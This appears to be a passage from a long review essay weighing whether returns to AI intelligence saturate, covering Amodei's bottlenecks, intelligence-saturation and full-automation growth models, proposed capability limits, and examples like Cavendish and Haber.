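The speed of the outside world limits how much intelligence can accelerate research. Cells and animals develop at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten. A lack of data is another limit. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

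Some systems are also too complex to predict. His example is the three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects, such as stars, move under one another's gravity. In chaotic systems like this, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting point ten times more accurately extends the useful forecast by only 3.3 days, and measuring it a thousand times more accurately extends it by ten days.

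Human constraints also limit what an AI can do. Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI with good values would not want to break the law or harm people to get round them. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fears have greatly reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. The last constraint is physics, since nothing travels faster than light, and chips become unreliable if engineers pack too many transistors into each square centimetre.

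Amodei expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to loosen. He writes that intelligence is "heavily bottlenecked" at first but increasingly "routes around" the other factors, for example when researchers use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals. If finding ways around these limits takes intelligence, a more intelligent system might find them sooner, so extra intelligence that seems to add little over one year could add a lot over twenty.

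His forecast for biology is similar. He expects progress at ten times the usual pace, rather than a hundred times, because some experiments and some equipment design have to happen in sequence. Yet he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, while being very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one. A thousand years of progress in ten years is an average of 100 a year, so he doubts only that this pace could start at once. He describes the obstacle as a constant delay, with many lines of research running side by side, so it doesn't limit the benefits of greater intelligence.

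In his tenth footnote, Amodei says he thinks AI will probably build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because of the "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". On this view, AI could improve itself very rapidly, but science and the economy would not keep up, because experiments and institutions would limit what AI achieved outside the computer.

### The Machine God

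Amodei told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, in *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.* (2026), that he doubted a "Machine God" would be much more effective at such problems than "the 100 million geniuses". He said the ceiling for intelligence is extremely high in chess and Go, but in medicine people have to try things out and either comply with the law or change it. He called talk of turning a moon into a computer for an AI god a little sensationalistic.

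Later in the same interview he gave a different reason for the limit. He said an AI that did not have to care about people might go to Mars, fill it with automated factories and build its own society. He wants systems that improve human society, and there is a maximum rate at which they can do that in a "human and humane way". Some of the limit is therefore ethical. It applies to an AI that respects human laws and wishes, and we can infer little from it about what an AI that ignored them could do.

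Critics object, with some justification, that Amodei assumes without showing that the gains flatten out near the level of human genius. The five limits explain why returns to intelligence must eventually fall in many fields, but they apply to a doctoral student, a Nobel laureate and a superintelligence alike, so they don't imply that returns fall sharply at the level Amodei chose for powerful AI. The evidence he does offer about the top of the human range, in his account of biology's great discoveries, points to high returns.

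The critics also point out that human brains all weigh about three pounds and run on some 20 watts, yet people differ enormously in what they can discover. If such small differences in hardware and upbringing matter so much, they argue, it would be a coincidence if the useful range of intelligence ended just above the best human. They also cite the progress of AI from AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012 by sorting photographs into categories, to current systems that write complex software. Even if there is a ceiling on useful intelligence, another advance of that size might still be possible before AI reaches it.

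Another argument is that the known fundamental laws of physics fit on a postcard, so in principle many experiments merely save people a calculation that is too long to carry out. A superintelligence would still have to collect facts about living things, because the laws describe how things change but not what is there to begin with. Nobody could deduce from them that dogs exist, let alone what causes a dog's cancer. A superintelligence might need far fewer facts than human scientists do, but neither Amodei nor his critics can say how many fewer, and their disagreement depends on that number.

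A more charitable reading is that Amodei chose not to write about much greater intelligence. His essay covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, and he says he avoids a "sci-fi" tone because it makes people take the subject less seriously. His remark to Douthat fits this reading less well, because there he explicitly compared the two levels and doubted that the higher one would add much.

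### Is human reasoning already near its best?

Amodei's limits lie outside the mind, but other writers suspect that thinking itself can't get much better than it already is. The economist Noah Smith discusses several of them on his blog Noahpinion (2026). The AI researcher François Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio with an optimal value. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because at some point the ball is round enough. For example, if a mind already learns 80 per cent of what anyone could learn from a set of facts, a perfect mind would learn only a quarter more.

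Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that prediction in many fields has an "irreducible error" due to chance, and that human performance is already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Suppose the best possible use of all available information gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning. A perfect forecaster who says 70 per cent still has an expected squared error of 0.21, because the candidate may lose. A good forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.22, so unlimited intelligence would remove less than a twentieth of that forecaster's error.

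The calculation is correct, but the 70 per cent depends on which information counts as available. The figure would be different for a system that could read every local newspaper or think of a better question to put to voters. Small improvements can also be worth a lot when a task has many steps. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step task without error 37 per cent of the time. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises that figure to 90 per cent.

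A year before Chollet, Smith raised the possibility that people are close to the theoretical maximum at drawing patterns from sparse data and forming judgements. That would explain why talking to the mathematician Terence Tao about mathematics feels like talking to a superhuman, while his advice on where to have lunch would be no better than that of any fairly clever person. By the time of the 2026 article, an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra, but Smith observed that people lived much as before and that productivity growth was decent but unremarkable. The investor Clifford Sosin concluded that superintelligence had arrived and turned out to be "kind of incremental".

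That conclusion is premature. The systems he means were best at mathematics and programming, not at everything. Companies also take time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and the biotechnology writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions for the slow effect. One would expect the economy to have barely changed months after a breakthrough, whether the returns to greater intelligence are low or just slow to arrive.

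Smith thinks AI could be hugely valuable even if raw intelligence has a ceiling. Companies can run more copies of an AI by building more data centres. AI could also record the many small tricks that make a factory work, which no single employee knows in full. He cites the German firm Zeiss, whose mirrors for chipmaking machines are so smooth that one enlarged to the size of Germany would have no bump higher than a millimetre. And AI might discover regularities in economics or plasma behaviour that are too complicated for any person to grasp. Smith calls these "cloud laws".

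Copying fits the sceptical view well because expert-level AI can already be copied, but cloud laws do not fit it well. An AI that controls plasma by using regularities no human can understand is superhuman at physics, whether it reasons better than people or holds more data in memory. Chollet treats speed and unlimited memory as separate from intelligence, and thinks people can mostly get these advantages from external tools. So even if intelligence has the ceiling he describes, superintelligence may be able to do much more than expert-level AI.

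### A model of intelligence saturation

The neuroscientist Kording and the labour economist Marinescu, both at the University of Pennsylvania, present the most explicit model of diminishing returns in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They define intelligence saturation as the point beyond which more intelligence adds almost nothing because physical inputs limit the result. In an article for the news site Transformer, *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they explain that a baseball player with an infinitely powerful brain would still miss some balls because arms can only reach so far and move so fast.

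They divide the economy by whether people can do the work remotely. Writing software belongs to the intelligence sector. Surgery and classroom teaching belong to the physical sector, although both require a great deal of thought. If *P* is the output of the physical sector and *I* that of the intelligence sector, total output is

*Y* = [*τP*^*ρ* + (1−*τ*)*I*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

where *τ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the physical sector. The exponent *ρ* corresponds to a σ of 1/(1−*ρ*), so the two outputs are complements when *ρ* is negative. This is the equation that Jones and Tonetti use, with −*ρ* in place of their *k*. With a negative *ρ*, the second term again shrinks towards zero as *I* grows, and total output approaches *τ*^(1/*ρ*)·*P*.

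If *τ* = 0.5 and *ρ* = −1, then σ is 0.5 and the equation simplifies to *Y* = 2*PI*/(*P*+*I*). When *I* equals *P*, output is *P*. When *I* rises to 10*P*, output is 20/11 of *P*, or about 1.82*P*. As *I* grows without limit, output approaches 2*P*. The first tenfold increase in intelligence therefore raises output by 82 per cent, and all further increases combined can raise it from there by at most 10 per cent.

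The result changes a good deal if we use Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, *τ* = 0.2 and σ = 0.6, which makes *ρ* about −2/3.

| Intelligence output | Total output if *τ* = 0.5, *ρ* = −1 | Total output if *τ* = 0.2, *ρ* = −2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | *P* | *P* |
| 10*P* | 1.82*P* | 4.4*P* |
| 100*P* | 1.98*P* | 8.7*P* |
| Unlimited | 2*P* | 11.2*P* |
| Further gain from 10*P* to unlimited | 10% | 154% |

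Output is bounded in both columns, but in the second, most of the gain comes after the first tenfold increase. Kording and Marinescu also test a *ρ* of −0.1. With the same *τ*, the ceiling is almost ten million times *P*, which is too high for saturation to be a practical concern.

They acknowledge that little is known about these numbers. Like Jones and Tonetti, they borrow σ from studies of labour and capital. They chose *τ* = 0.2 to illustrate their main subject, a path on which wages first rise and then fall as automation proceeds. Their baseline also includes enough AI to take over every intelligence task. By their formula, adding unlimited AI after that point would still more than triple output. The model shows that saturation follows from complementarity, but not that it occurs near the human level. Its *I* measures the amount of thinking done, without distinguishing more copies from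 better minds.

The ceiling is also a multiple of *P*, so it rises whenever the physical sector grows. Kording and Marinescu treat *P* as nearly fixed because physical inputs improve much more slowly than AI. Capital input in the United States grew by 3.4 per cent a year from 1987 to 2024. The average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of doing a given task with AI has recently halved about every six months.

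A reader of the Transformer article objected that intelligence could design robots and the factories that make them, and so very quickly extend its influence over the physical world. A commenter on Kording's summary of *Intelligence saturation* suggested that a lack of intelligence may be holding robots back more than their hardware is. If so, past robot prices are a poor guide, because *P* would start to depend on *I*. *Intelligence saturation* does consider robots that replace people in much physical work. In that case, one could rename the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" without changing the equations. But the ceiling would then depend on how much work only people can do, and intelligence might shrink that amount.

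### Evidence from the human range

Kording and Marinescu support their model with several kinds of evidence that extra intelligence has brought limited rewards so far. Among the top 3 per cent of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise. Starting in the 1920s, the psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140, and most did reasonably well in life but were not wildly successful. Two children rejected from the study because their IQs were too low later won Nobel Prizes.

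These findings are weak evidence about minds beyond the human range. An IQ score ranks a person against other people and does not measure an amount of ability, so there is no scale along which to extend the curve. Pay at the very top depends on luck, connections and choice of career as well as ability. A childhood test missed whatever later won the two rejected laureates the prize, so their cases don't show that having more of it would bring small returns.

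The evidence on research is more substantial. The number of researchers keeps rising, but each produces fewer ideas. Kording and Marinescu estimate that research productivity falls by 8 to 10 per cent a year, which would halve it every seven or eight years. In medicine, productivity kept falling even as researchers acquired far better computers. But this evidence concerns adding people of roughly the same ability. If anything, it should lower expectations for a million extra copies of a competent chemist. It doesn't show whether a much better chemist would run into the same difficulties, and exceptional ability may matter most in fields whose easy discoveries are gone. Kording and Marinescu also mention one exception to the trend, which is that patents in computers and electronics have become more innovative since the 1980s.

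A third comparison is information technology, which added no more than one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, even though computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. This shows that an economy can absorb a vast increase in one kind of mental work without explosive growth. But people still had to decide what to calculate, as in Jones's example of the matrix, and more intelligent machines would supply that judgement as well.

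The paper's most recent data concern chatbot use. Danish workers who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their time. In American surveys from August and November 2024, users reported saving 5.4 per cent, or 1.4 per cent when averaged over all workers. Studies of particular tasks found productivity gains of 15 to 56 per cent. The overall savings may be smaller because other parts of a job hold workers back, or because few people used the chatbots for much of their work. Either way, the AI of 2024 was below expert level at most jobs, so these figures are evidence only about the returns to intelligence up to that level.

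This evidence is a reason to doubt that output rises in proportion to intelligence, and it shows that concern about bottlenecks doesn't come only from a failure of imagination. But all of it involves humans, or machines with narrower intelligence than a human's. Extending the pattern to superintelligence assumes that the same obstacles would stop a mind able to redesign the experiment or the machine.

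### What a capability limit would cost

Some people conclude from diminishing returns that we would lose little by adopting a capability limit, a rule that stops AI from being developed beyond a chosen level. Kording and Marinescu make a cautious argument of this type. They write that slowing automation sacrifices growth, but that this is "less costly the more intelligence saturation there is", and that it gives businesses time to invest in the physical capital that keeps wages up. They want to pace the use of AI and say explicitly that this does not mean halting its development.

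The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes much further. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human*, he proposes closing the "Gates" to superintelligence and to full artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these properties, such as the Go program AlphaGo or a general assistant that works under human control. He writes that "we may lose surprisingly little" of AI's benefit.

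Aguirre would set the limit on AI lower than diminishing returns might justify. He would rule out a fully autonomous AI that matched human experts across all fields, so he would give up part of the step to the expert level as well as the step beyond it. He writes that the world doesn't need "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", because AI tools can bring out the genius of millions of people. Amodei's country of geniuses is such a server farm, and he expects it to produce the compressed century of medicine. The two men disagree about how much the tools alone would achieve.

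Aguirre relies mainly on an argument about risk rather than on intelligence saturation. If people wait, they can still build AGI once they know how to do it safely, and they avoid the risk of losing everything by rushing. He concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". His argument works even if superintelligence would be immensely useful, but only if the limit is temporary, because a permanent one would forgo a large benefit.

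Diminishing returns would keep the loss from the limit small only if returns were already low at the level where governments set it. Amodei's doubts about a Machine God would at most support a limit above the level of his country of geniuses. Kording and Marinescu's model can't be used to estimate the loss from a limit at the expert level either. Companies could still add as many copies as they liked under such a limit, so *I* could keep growing. The loss would be the ideas that no number of copies would ever find, or would find only much later, and the model has no term for those.

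Low returns might also weaken the case for having a limit at all. In *The Three AI Pills*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that people who expect AI to have a great impact on the physical world usually see great danger as well, while others expect the practical value of more intelligence to level off. Someone who thinks that a superintelligence could do little more good than a team of experts may suspect that it could do little more harm, but this inference is shaky because many of the obstacles on Amodei's list, such as safety rules and the consent of patients, would do much less to slow an AI or a criminal that ignored them.

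Delay does harm even if the returns to intelligence are low in the long run. Aguirre writes that if the world waits, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". The exceptions are the people who die in the meantime of diseases that a more capable AI would have cured. The number of these deaths depends on how much sooner superintelligence would find the cures than expert-level AI working with human scientists would.

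## The case that full automation removes the bottleneck

In the models of Jones and Tonetti and of Kording and Marinescu, output has a ceiling because some essential work stays with people or depends on slow physical inputs. Other economists accept this reasoning but argue that the ceiling lasts only until machines can do every essential task.

Labour is a bottleneck because investment cannot increase the number of workers the way it can increase the number of factories. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot readily grow in line with the economy. Full automation would change that, because investment could then buy more machines to do the work.

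### Why output becomes proportional to capital

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, set out the steps. At present machines need people to work with them, so extra machines add less and less unless the workforce grows too. Now suppose that a machine can do anything a worker can. Output is then

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

where *K* is the number of machines, *L* the number of workers, and *A* and *B* what each machine and each worker produces in a year. The workforce stays the same while owners keep reinvesting in machines, so *BL* becomes a negligible part of the total and output approaches *AK*. From then on, twice as many machines produce twice as much. If a machine costs one unit of output and people reinvest a share *s*, output grows at a rate of *sA* a year even if nobody invents anything. If research also raises *A*, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

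For example, an economy might have 100 machines and produce 100 units a year. Building a machine takes one unit of output, machines never wear out, and people reinvest 20 per cent of output. In the first case below, production needs a fixed workforce, and output rises with the cube root of the number of machines. In the other two, machines can replace workers.

| Year | Fixed workforce | Machines replace workers | Machines replace workers and improve by 3% a year |
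|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 128 | 249 | 304 |
| 10 | 152 | 619 | 1,058 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,834 | 20,813 |
| Growth in year 20 | 1.9% | 20% | 39% |

If technology improved by 3 per cent a year, the first economy would benefit too, but its growth would settle at about 4.5 per cent instead of accelerating.

The 20 per cent in the third column depends on machines that earn back their price in a year. The American capital stock is worth about three and a half times annual output. At that ratio, reinvesting 20 per cent of output would give growth of less than 6 per cent, even before subtracting depreciation. Full automation therefore brings very fast growth only if the machines that replace people are cheap.

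Machines must also be able to build more machines. An earlier version of the review, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* (2020), covers a model in which robots replace workers in ordinary production, but building robots still takes some human work. Those robots raise the ceiling on output without removing it, and growth continues only if robots can do enough of the work of building robots. If machines could build more machines without human help but consumer goods still required human work, the number of machines would grow explosively, while consumption would grow only as fast as that human work became more productive.

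The same review describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which robots that can do any job are possible from the start but cost more than people. The productivity of capital doubles every two years, and at first the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once robots become cheaper than workers, growth jumps to 45 per cent a year, even though the robots' abilities have not improved.

### The second loop, through research

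If machines also do the research, growth can reinforce itself in another way. Let *d* be the percentage by which output rises when every input that investment can increase grows by 1 per cent, with technology unchanged. Let *r* be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort grows by 1 per cent. An extra 1 per cent of machines, some of them doing research, then leads to *d* + *r* per cent more output, which pays for more machines. Growth accelerates if *d* + *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

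The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues put *r* at about 0.32 for the American economy. Under full automation, *d* should be close to 1, because a second copy of every factory and every digital worker would double output. The sum of *r* and *d* is then about 1.32, and growth accelerates. If machines automate only research, and production still needs people, *d* is perhaps a third and the sum is about 0.65. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that automating research alone would be enough, although it could speed the arrival of machines that automate production.

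The true *r* may be higher for AI. The average ability of researchers has fallen as research has expanded, whereas a company can copy its best AI system as often as it likes. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that *r* would be about 0.6 without this decline, which brings the sum for automated research alone to 0.93, still just short of 1. In semiconductors *r* may be as high as 5 and in software above 1, so research in those fields might accelerate on its own.

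### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the case most fully in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They define explosive growth as world output rising to at least 30 per cent above its previous peak within a year, and suggest three possible causes. One is the research loop, which works for any *d* above 0.68 if *r* is 0.32.

Growth also depends on how fast companies could add digital workers. In a simple model without any new technology, growth passes 30 per cent if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output reinvested. At a share of 20 per cent, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that same cost from 2023 hardware prices, assuming that software needs 10^15 calculations a second to match a human brain. If it needs ten times as many, people would have to reinvest everything they produce to reach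 30 per cent growth. Cheaper chips lower the cost, but the estimate leaves out robot bodies. Adding one industrial robot per digital worker, at the 2025 average price of about $20,000, would raise the required share from 20 to 36 per cent, and the average industrial robot cannot do most physical jobs.

The last driver is a one-off jump in output that occurs even if people keep some tasks. Suppose 10 per cent of tasks still need people, machines supply unlimited amounts of everything else, and all the displaced workers move into the remaining tasks. Output then rises 100-fold if σ is 0.5. At Jones and Tonetti's preferred value of 0.3, it rises 27-fold, or 39 per cent a year if the change takes ten years and 12 per cent a year if it takes thirty. If the displaced workers stopped working instead, the increases would be only tenfold and 2.7-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu call this argument less robust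 than the other two.

They then go through nine objections and estimate how likely each is to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Their reply | Chance of blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Restrictions would have to hold almost everywhere for decades, against huge incentives | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold | 10–33% |
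| Automation will be slow | A delay of more than 40 years is implausible, and the last tasks bring the largest gains | 10–33% |
| AI will be too unreliable to deploy | People would have to keep about a quarter of all tasks, with σ near a third | 10–33% |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Agencies' errors have been small, and their methods would adapt | 10–33% |
| Research will be harder than expected | Cheap digital workers could be enough without it | 1–10% |
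| People will want goods made by people | Output could still rise eightfold if they insisted on this for a quarter of tasks | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them replaced labour in general | 1–10% |
| Physics sets limits | They are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

If the nine objections were independent, these ranges would imply a 9 to 57 per cent chance that none succeeds. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that if AI can do nearly all work, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66 per cent). Their figure is higher because they expect that if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. They write that the most plausible common cause is the "overall level of problem-solving capabilities" of many human-level or superhuman minds working in parallel. If such minds are good at getting round one bottleneck, they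 are probably good at getting round others.

Their estimate therefore depends partly on the economic value of superhuman abilities, which they say they do not know and list among the main reasons to avoid confidence. They ask how much more a person would be worth with a brain ten times larger or faster. They suggest only that doubling a brain's size might quadruple its value, and warn that this could be naive. If superhuman intelligence proved extremely powerful, they would think explosive growth more likely, because such growth might not require a large increase in computing power.

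### Models with bottlenecks built in

Epoch AI, where Erdil and Besiroglu worked, later built the simulation described in *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online. In the simulation, investment buys chips and better software, the resulting computing power automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. Building chips and factories quickly costs extra. Users choose how strongly tasks complement one another and whether displaced workers move to the remaining tasks or stop working, and they can add a fixed input such as land.

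With its default settings, the simulation produces the 30 per cent growth in Cunningham's list of forecasts. Trammell and Korinek report that it also allows for nearly complete automation of research within several years. So complementary tasks do not prevent explosive growth in this model. But the model uses one measure of computing power for all tasks and does not distinguish manual work from cognitive work. Enough chips eventually automate the electrician's job as well as the accountant's, and no new human tasks appear. The simulation therefore does not test whether more computing power will lead to robots, which a sceptic might doubt.

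Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors in which progress in one helps the others. In their simulation, complete automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where the equations give infinite growth. This suggests that growth could take off before every field is fully automated. They find that bottlenecks do not change the result "if task automation advances sufficiently fast". Jones and Tonetti's simulations depend on a similar condition, so the two sides disagree more about how fast machines will take over the remaining tasks than about the mathematics.

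### Work the economy can grow without

Yale economist Pascual Restrepo offers a different reason why some human tasks might not hold the economy back. He separates bottleneck work from all other work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) defines a task as bottleneck work if output can grow without limit only when the amount of the task, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. Generating electricity probably qualifies, but acting on stage probably does not. Restrepo expects machines to take over all bottleneck work eventually. People could go on acting, but wages would fall to the cost of the computing power that could replace workers, and workers' share of total income would approach zero.

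Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, which rules out Restrepo's distinction between tasks the economy needs in order to grow and tasks it can grow without. If he is right, the number of tasks that people keep is little help in predicting growth unless those tasks are shown to be essential.

Bara, who teaches at the ESADE business school, replies that physical tasks may remain bottlenecks for a long time. He relies on Moravec's paradox, that tasks people find effortless, such as picking up a cup, often take far more computation than mathematics does. In his example, an hour of physical work needs ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, and workers still earn half of all income in the years between.

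Bara's dates are not usable as forecasts. His introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 calculations a second, but his example uses 10^22 a year, some 30 million times less, and a workforce of about half a million. Using 10^22 a second and a billion physical workers shortens the example's 92 years to about 44. That falls to 10 or 11 years if computing power also keeps doubling every ten months, as Trammell and Korinek say the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has done for six years. Computation is only part of the difficulty, because robots also need good hands.

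The example is also weaker evidence against fast growth than one might expect. Bara sets σ between cognitive and physical work to 1. Even if machines never learned any physical task, his economy would grow half as fast as its computing power, or about 10 per cent a year. The effect on growth again depends on σ, since Baumol's limit would apply if it were below 1. His paper is thus mainly a reason to expect that workers with physical skills will keep earning a good income.

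### Do the results need exact assumptions?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation's reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, objects that a small difference in *d* completely changes the long-run outcome in such models. If *d* is exactly 1 and technology stays the same, growth continues at a constant rate forever. If *d* is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output reaches infinity in a finite time. Nobody can measure returns to scale precisely enough to tell these cases apart, especially for an economy that does not exist yet.

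The objection is correct about the distant future but matters much less over a few decades. If land and other natural resources keep *d* at 0.95, then even with no new technology, a stock of machines that at first grew by 20 per cent a year would still grow by 16 per cent a year after increasing a hundredfold. If technology also grew at a steady rate, whatever the source, output would eventually grow 20 times as fast as technology, compared with 1.5 times when people do two thirds of the work. The research loop also has a margin, because with *d* at 0.95, *r* only has to exceed 0.05, and Bloom's estimate is six times that.

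These margins could shrink if natural resources are hard to replace. Their share of income would then rise as everything else became abundant, and *d* would fall. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition, growth would begin to slow once that share passed *r*, or about 32 per cent. The share is now below 5 per cent, so growth could accelerate for a long time before then.

The foundation also expects *r* to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, and doubts that gains from scale in one industry add up across the economy. A pizzeria that becomes more efficient as it grows will eventually run out of people who want pizza, and its ideas may not help anyone making hamburgers. This is a serious criticism of the research loop. Philip Trammell notes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that people in the effective altruism community who forecast AI's effects have almost always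 used one family of growth models, although economists use two. In some models of the other family, adding researchers cannot raise the rate of technological progress above a fixed limit, either because experiments have to be done in sequence or because faster invention leaves each inventor too little time to profit. But even in those models, growth accelerates once machines can do all production, since technology still improves at a steady rate and each generation of machines builds the next one faster.

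The prediction of infinite output also assumes that discoveries are used immediately, but companies need time to put them to use. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves that, in a model of automated research, any fixed delay removes the singularity. Growth is still extremely fast. If *r* is 2 and deployment takes a year, the level of technology eventually squares about once a year. Rejecting the literal infinity as an artefact of the equations is therefore not enough reason to expect ordinary growth.

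### What the machines have to be able to do

In these models, growth takes off once machines can do every kind of essential work at no more than human cost, even if they are not better than people at anything. A robot with the skill of an ordinary electrician would do more to bring that about than a program that proves theorems no mathematician can follow. Trammell and Korinek add that rapid progress in AI is not strictly necessary, because as long as machines could do all work at some price, rising wages would eventually make them worth buying.

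The argument is therefore a strong reply to the weak-link view over the long run, but it gives little support to the claim that superintelligence is needed. If expert-level AI could design and run the robots, the economy could still grow explosively after a government stopped AI development at that level. A superintelligence without robots would be subject to the same limit as any other source of cognitive work.

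Superhuman ability might still raise *r*. Human researchers have separate brains and exchange ideas slowly, while an AI company can build one larger system that might combine more ideas at once than any person can hold in mind. In a fully automated economy with *d* near 1, growth would accelerate even without a higher *r*, but a higher *r* would make it accelerate sooner.

The larger effect of superintelligence could come earlier, from shortening the time it takes to automate physical work. If expert-level AI needed forty years to develop robots that can do every essential job and superintelligence needed ten, both would lead to the same kind of economy, but superintelligence would get there thirty years sooner.

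## The case that superhuman ability finds ways around the bottleneck

The models with a ceiling calculate how much extra thinking would add if the physical side of the economy stayed fixed. People who expect a lot from superintelligence reply that good thinking changes the physical side too. A clever researcher can make an experiment unnecessary, and a clever engineer can replace a scarce material with a common one. Even Amodei expects intelligence to get around most obstacles in the long run. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, such inventions raise the ceiling, either by raising σ or by moving a task from the slow group to the fast one. Ability beyond the human level then matters in itself if superintelligence would make inventions of this kind that expert-level AI would miss or reach only much later.

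### More from the same data

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made this case in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a binary code, one flash a second for about seven weeks. The 4.2 million bits form a single picture of objects in a universe with different physics. The next picture arrives ten years later, and humanity has so long to think about each one that it can predict the fifth almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that no scientist, not even Einstein, has come close to making full use of the available evidence. He suggests that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame.

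He accepts that there is a limit to how much can be inferred from data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Picking the right theory out of a million equally likely ones therefore takes at least 20 bits, because 2^20 is just over a million. But an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits, so the limit is far above anything scientists achieve.

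The computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity* that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with less than three trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each several billion times as hard. A falling apple also looks the same whether the Earth attracts it or the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. After the first twenty frames, the next two thousand add almost no information.

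The history of general relativity supports both the claim that greater intelligence could draw more from existing data and the objection that this fails when nobody has recorded the quantity that matters. In 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was turning about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers had this evidence for more than fifty years before Einstein explained it in 1915, and a better mind might have explained it sooner. But nobody could have found the discrepancy without long records from good telescopes.

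Weather forecasting is a recent success. Conventional forecasts solve the equations of the atmosphere and cannot learn directly from past weather. *GraphCast* (2022) describes an AI model that learned from an existing archive of decades of weather data. The model beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures, and it produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

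Yudkowsky's story is weaker evidence for the value of superhuman ability than it first appears. Its heroes are very clever but still human, and they succeed because half a billion years pass for them in three days of alien time. Many fast copies of an expert-level AI would have a similar advantage.

### New instruments and cheaper inputs

If the right data do not exist, a better instrument may provide them at much lower cost. In 1774 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne measured how far a Scottish mountain pulled a plumb line sideways. A colleague used his measurements to calculate the Earth's density, but the result was almost a fifth too low. In 1798 Henry Cavendish came within about 1 per cent of the true value using a delicate balance in a draught-proof room, with a lead ball weighing about 160 kilograms in place of the mountain. Titotal rightly cites Cavendish's balance as proof that science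 needs purpose-built equipment, but it also shows how much less equipment a good design can require. This approach fails when nothing smaller or faster can stand in for what is being studied, as may be the case for a drug's effects over thirty years of human ageing.

Chemists have also replaced a scarce input with an abundant one. In 1898 the British chemist William Crookes warned that wheat growers would run short of nitrogen fertiliser, much of which came from deposits in Chile. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but plants cannot use it in that form. Fritz Haber found a way to turn it into ammonia, and by 1913 the German company BASF was producing ammonia on an industrial scale. An economist who measured σ between Chilean nitrate and other inputs in 1898 would have found it very low, but that estimate would have been useless twenty years later.

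Similar inventions could make today's low estimates of σ just as outdated. But a replacement usually needs inputs of its own. Haber's process replaced scarce nitrate with ammonia, which takes a lot of fuel to make. Replacement fails if the new input is as scarce as the old one, or if buyers want the original for its own sake.

### Machines for the work people still do

Some early inventors of sewing machines tried to copy the movements of a hand, passing the whole needle through the cloth and back. The successful machines of the 1840s put the eye near the needle's point and used a second thread from below, which nobody would do when sewing by hand. Similarly, a superintelligence might automate an electrician's job by redesigning the wiring so that a simple robot can install it, instead of building a robot with humanlike hands.

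Peter McCluskey, who writes as Bayesian Investor, expects general-purpose robots by about 2030. He concedes that people may keep caring for dementia patients or playing professional sports, but doubts that this would slow growth. In his view, robot software can already learn roughly as well as people can and mainly needs more computing power and data. He cites two recent robotics papers as evidence that better software can make up for clumsy hardware.

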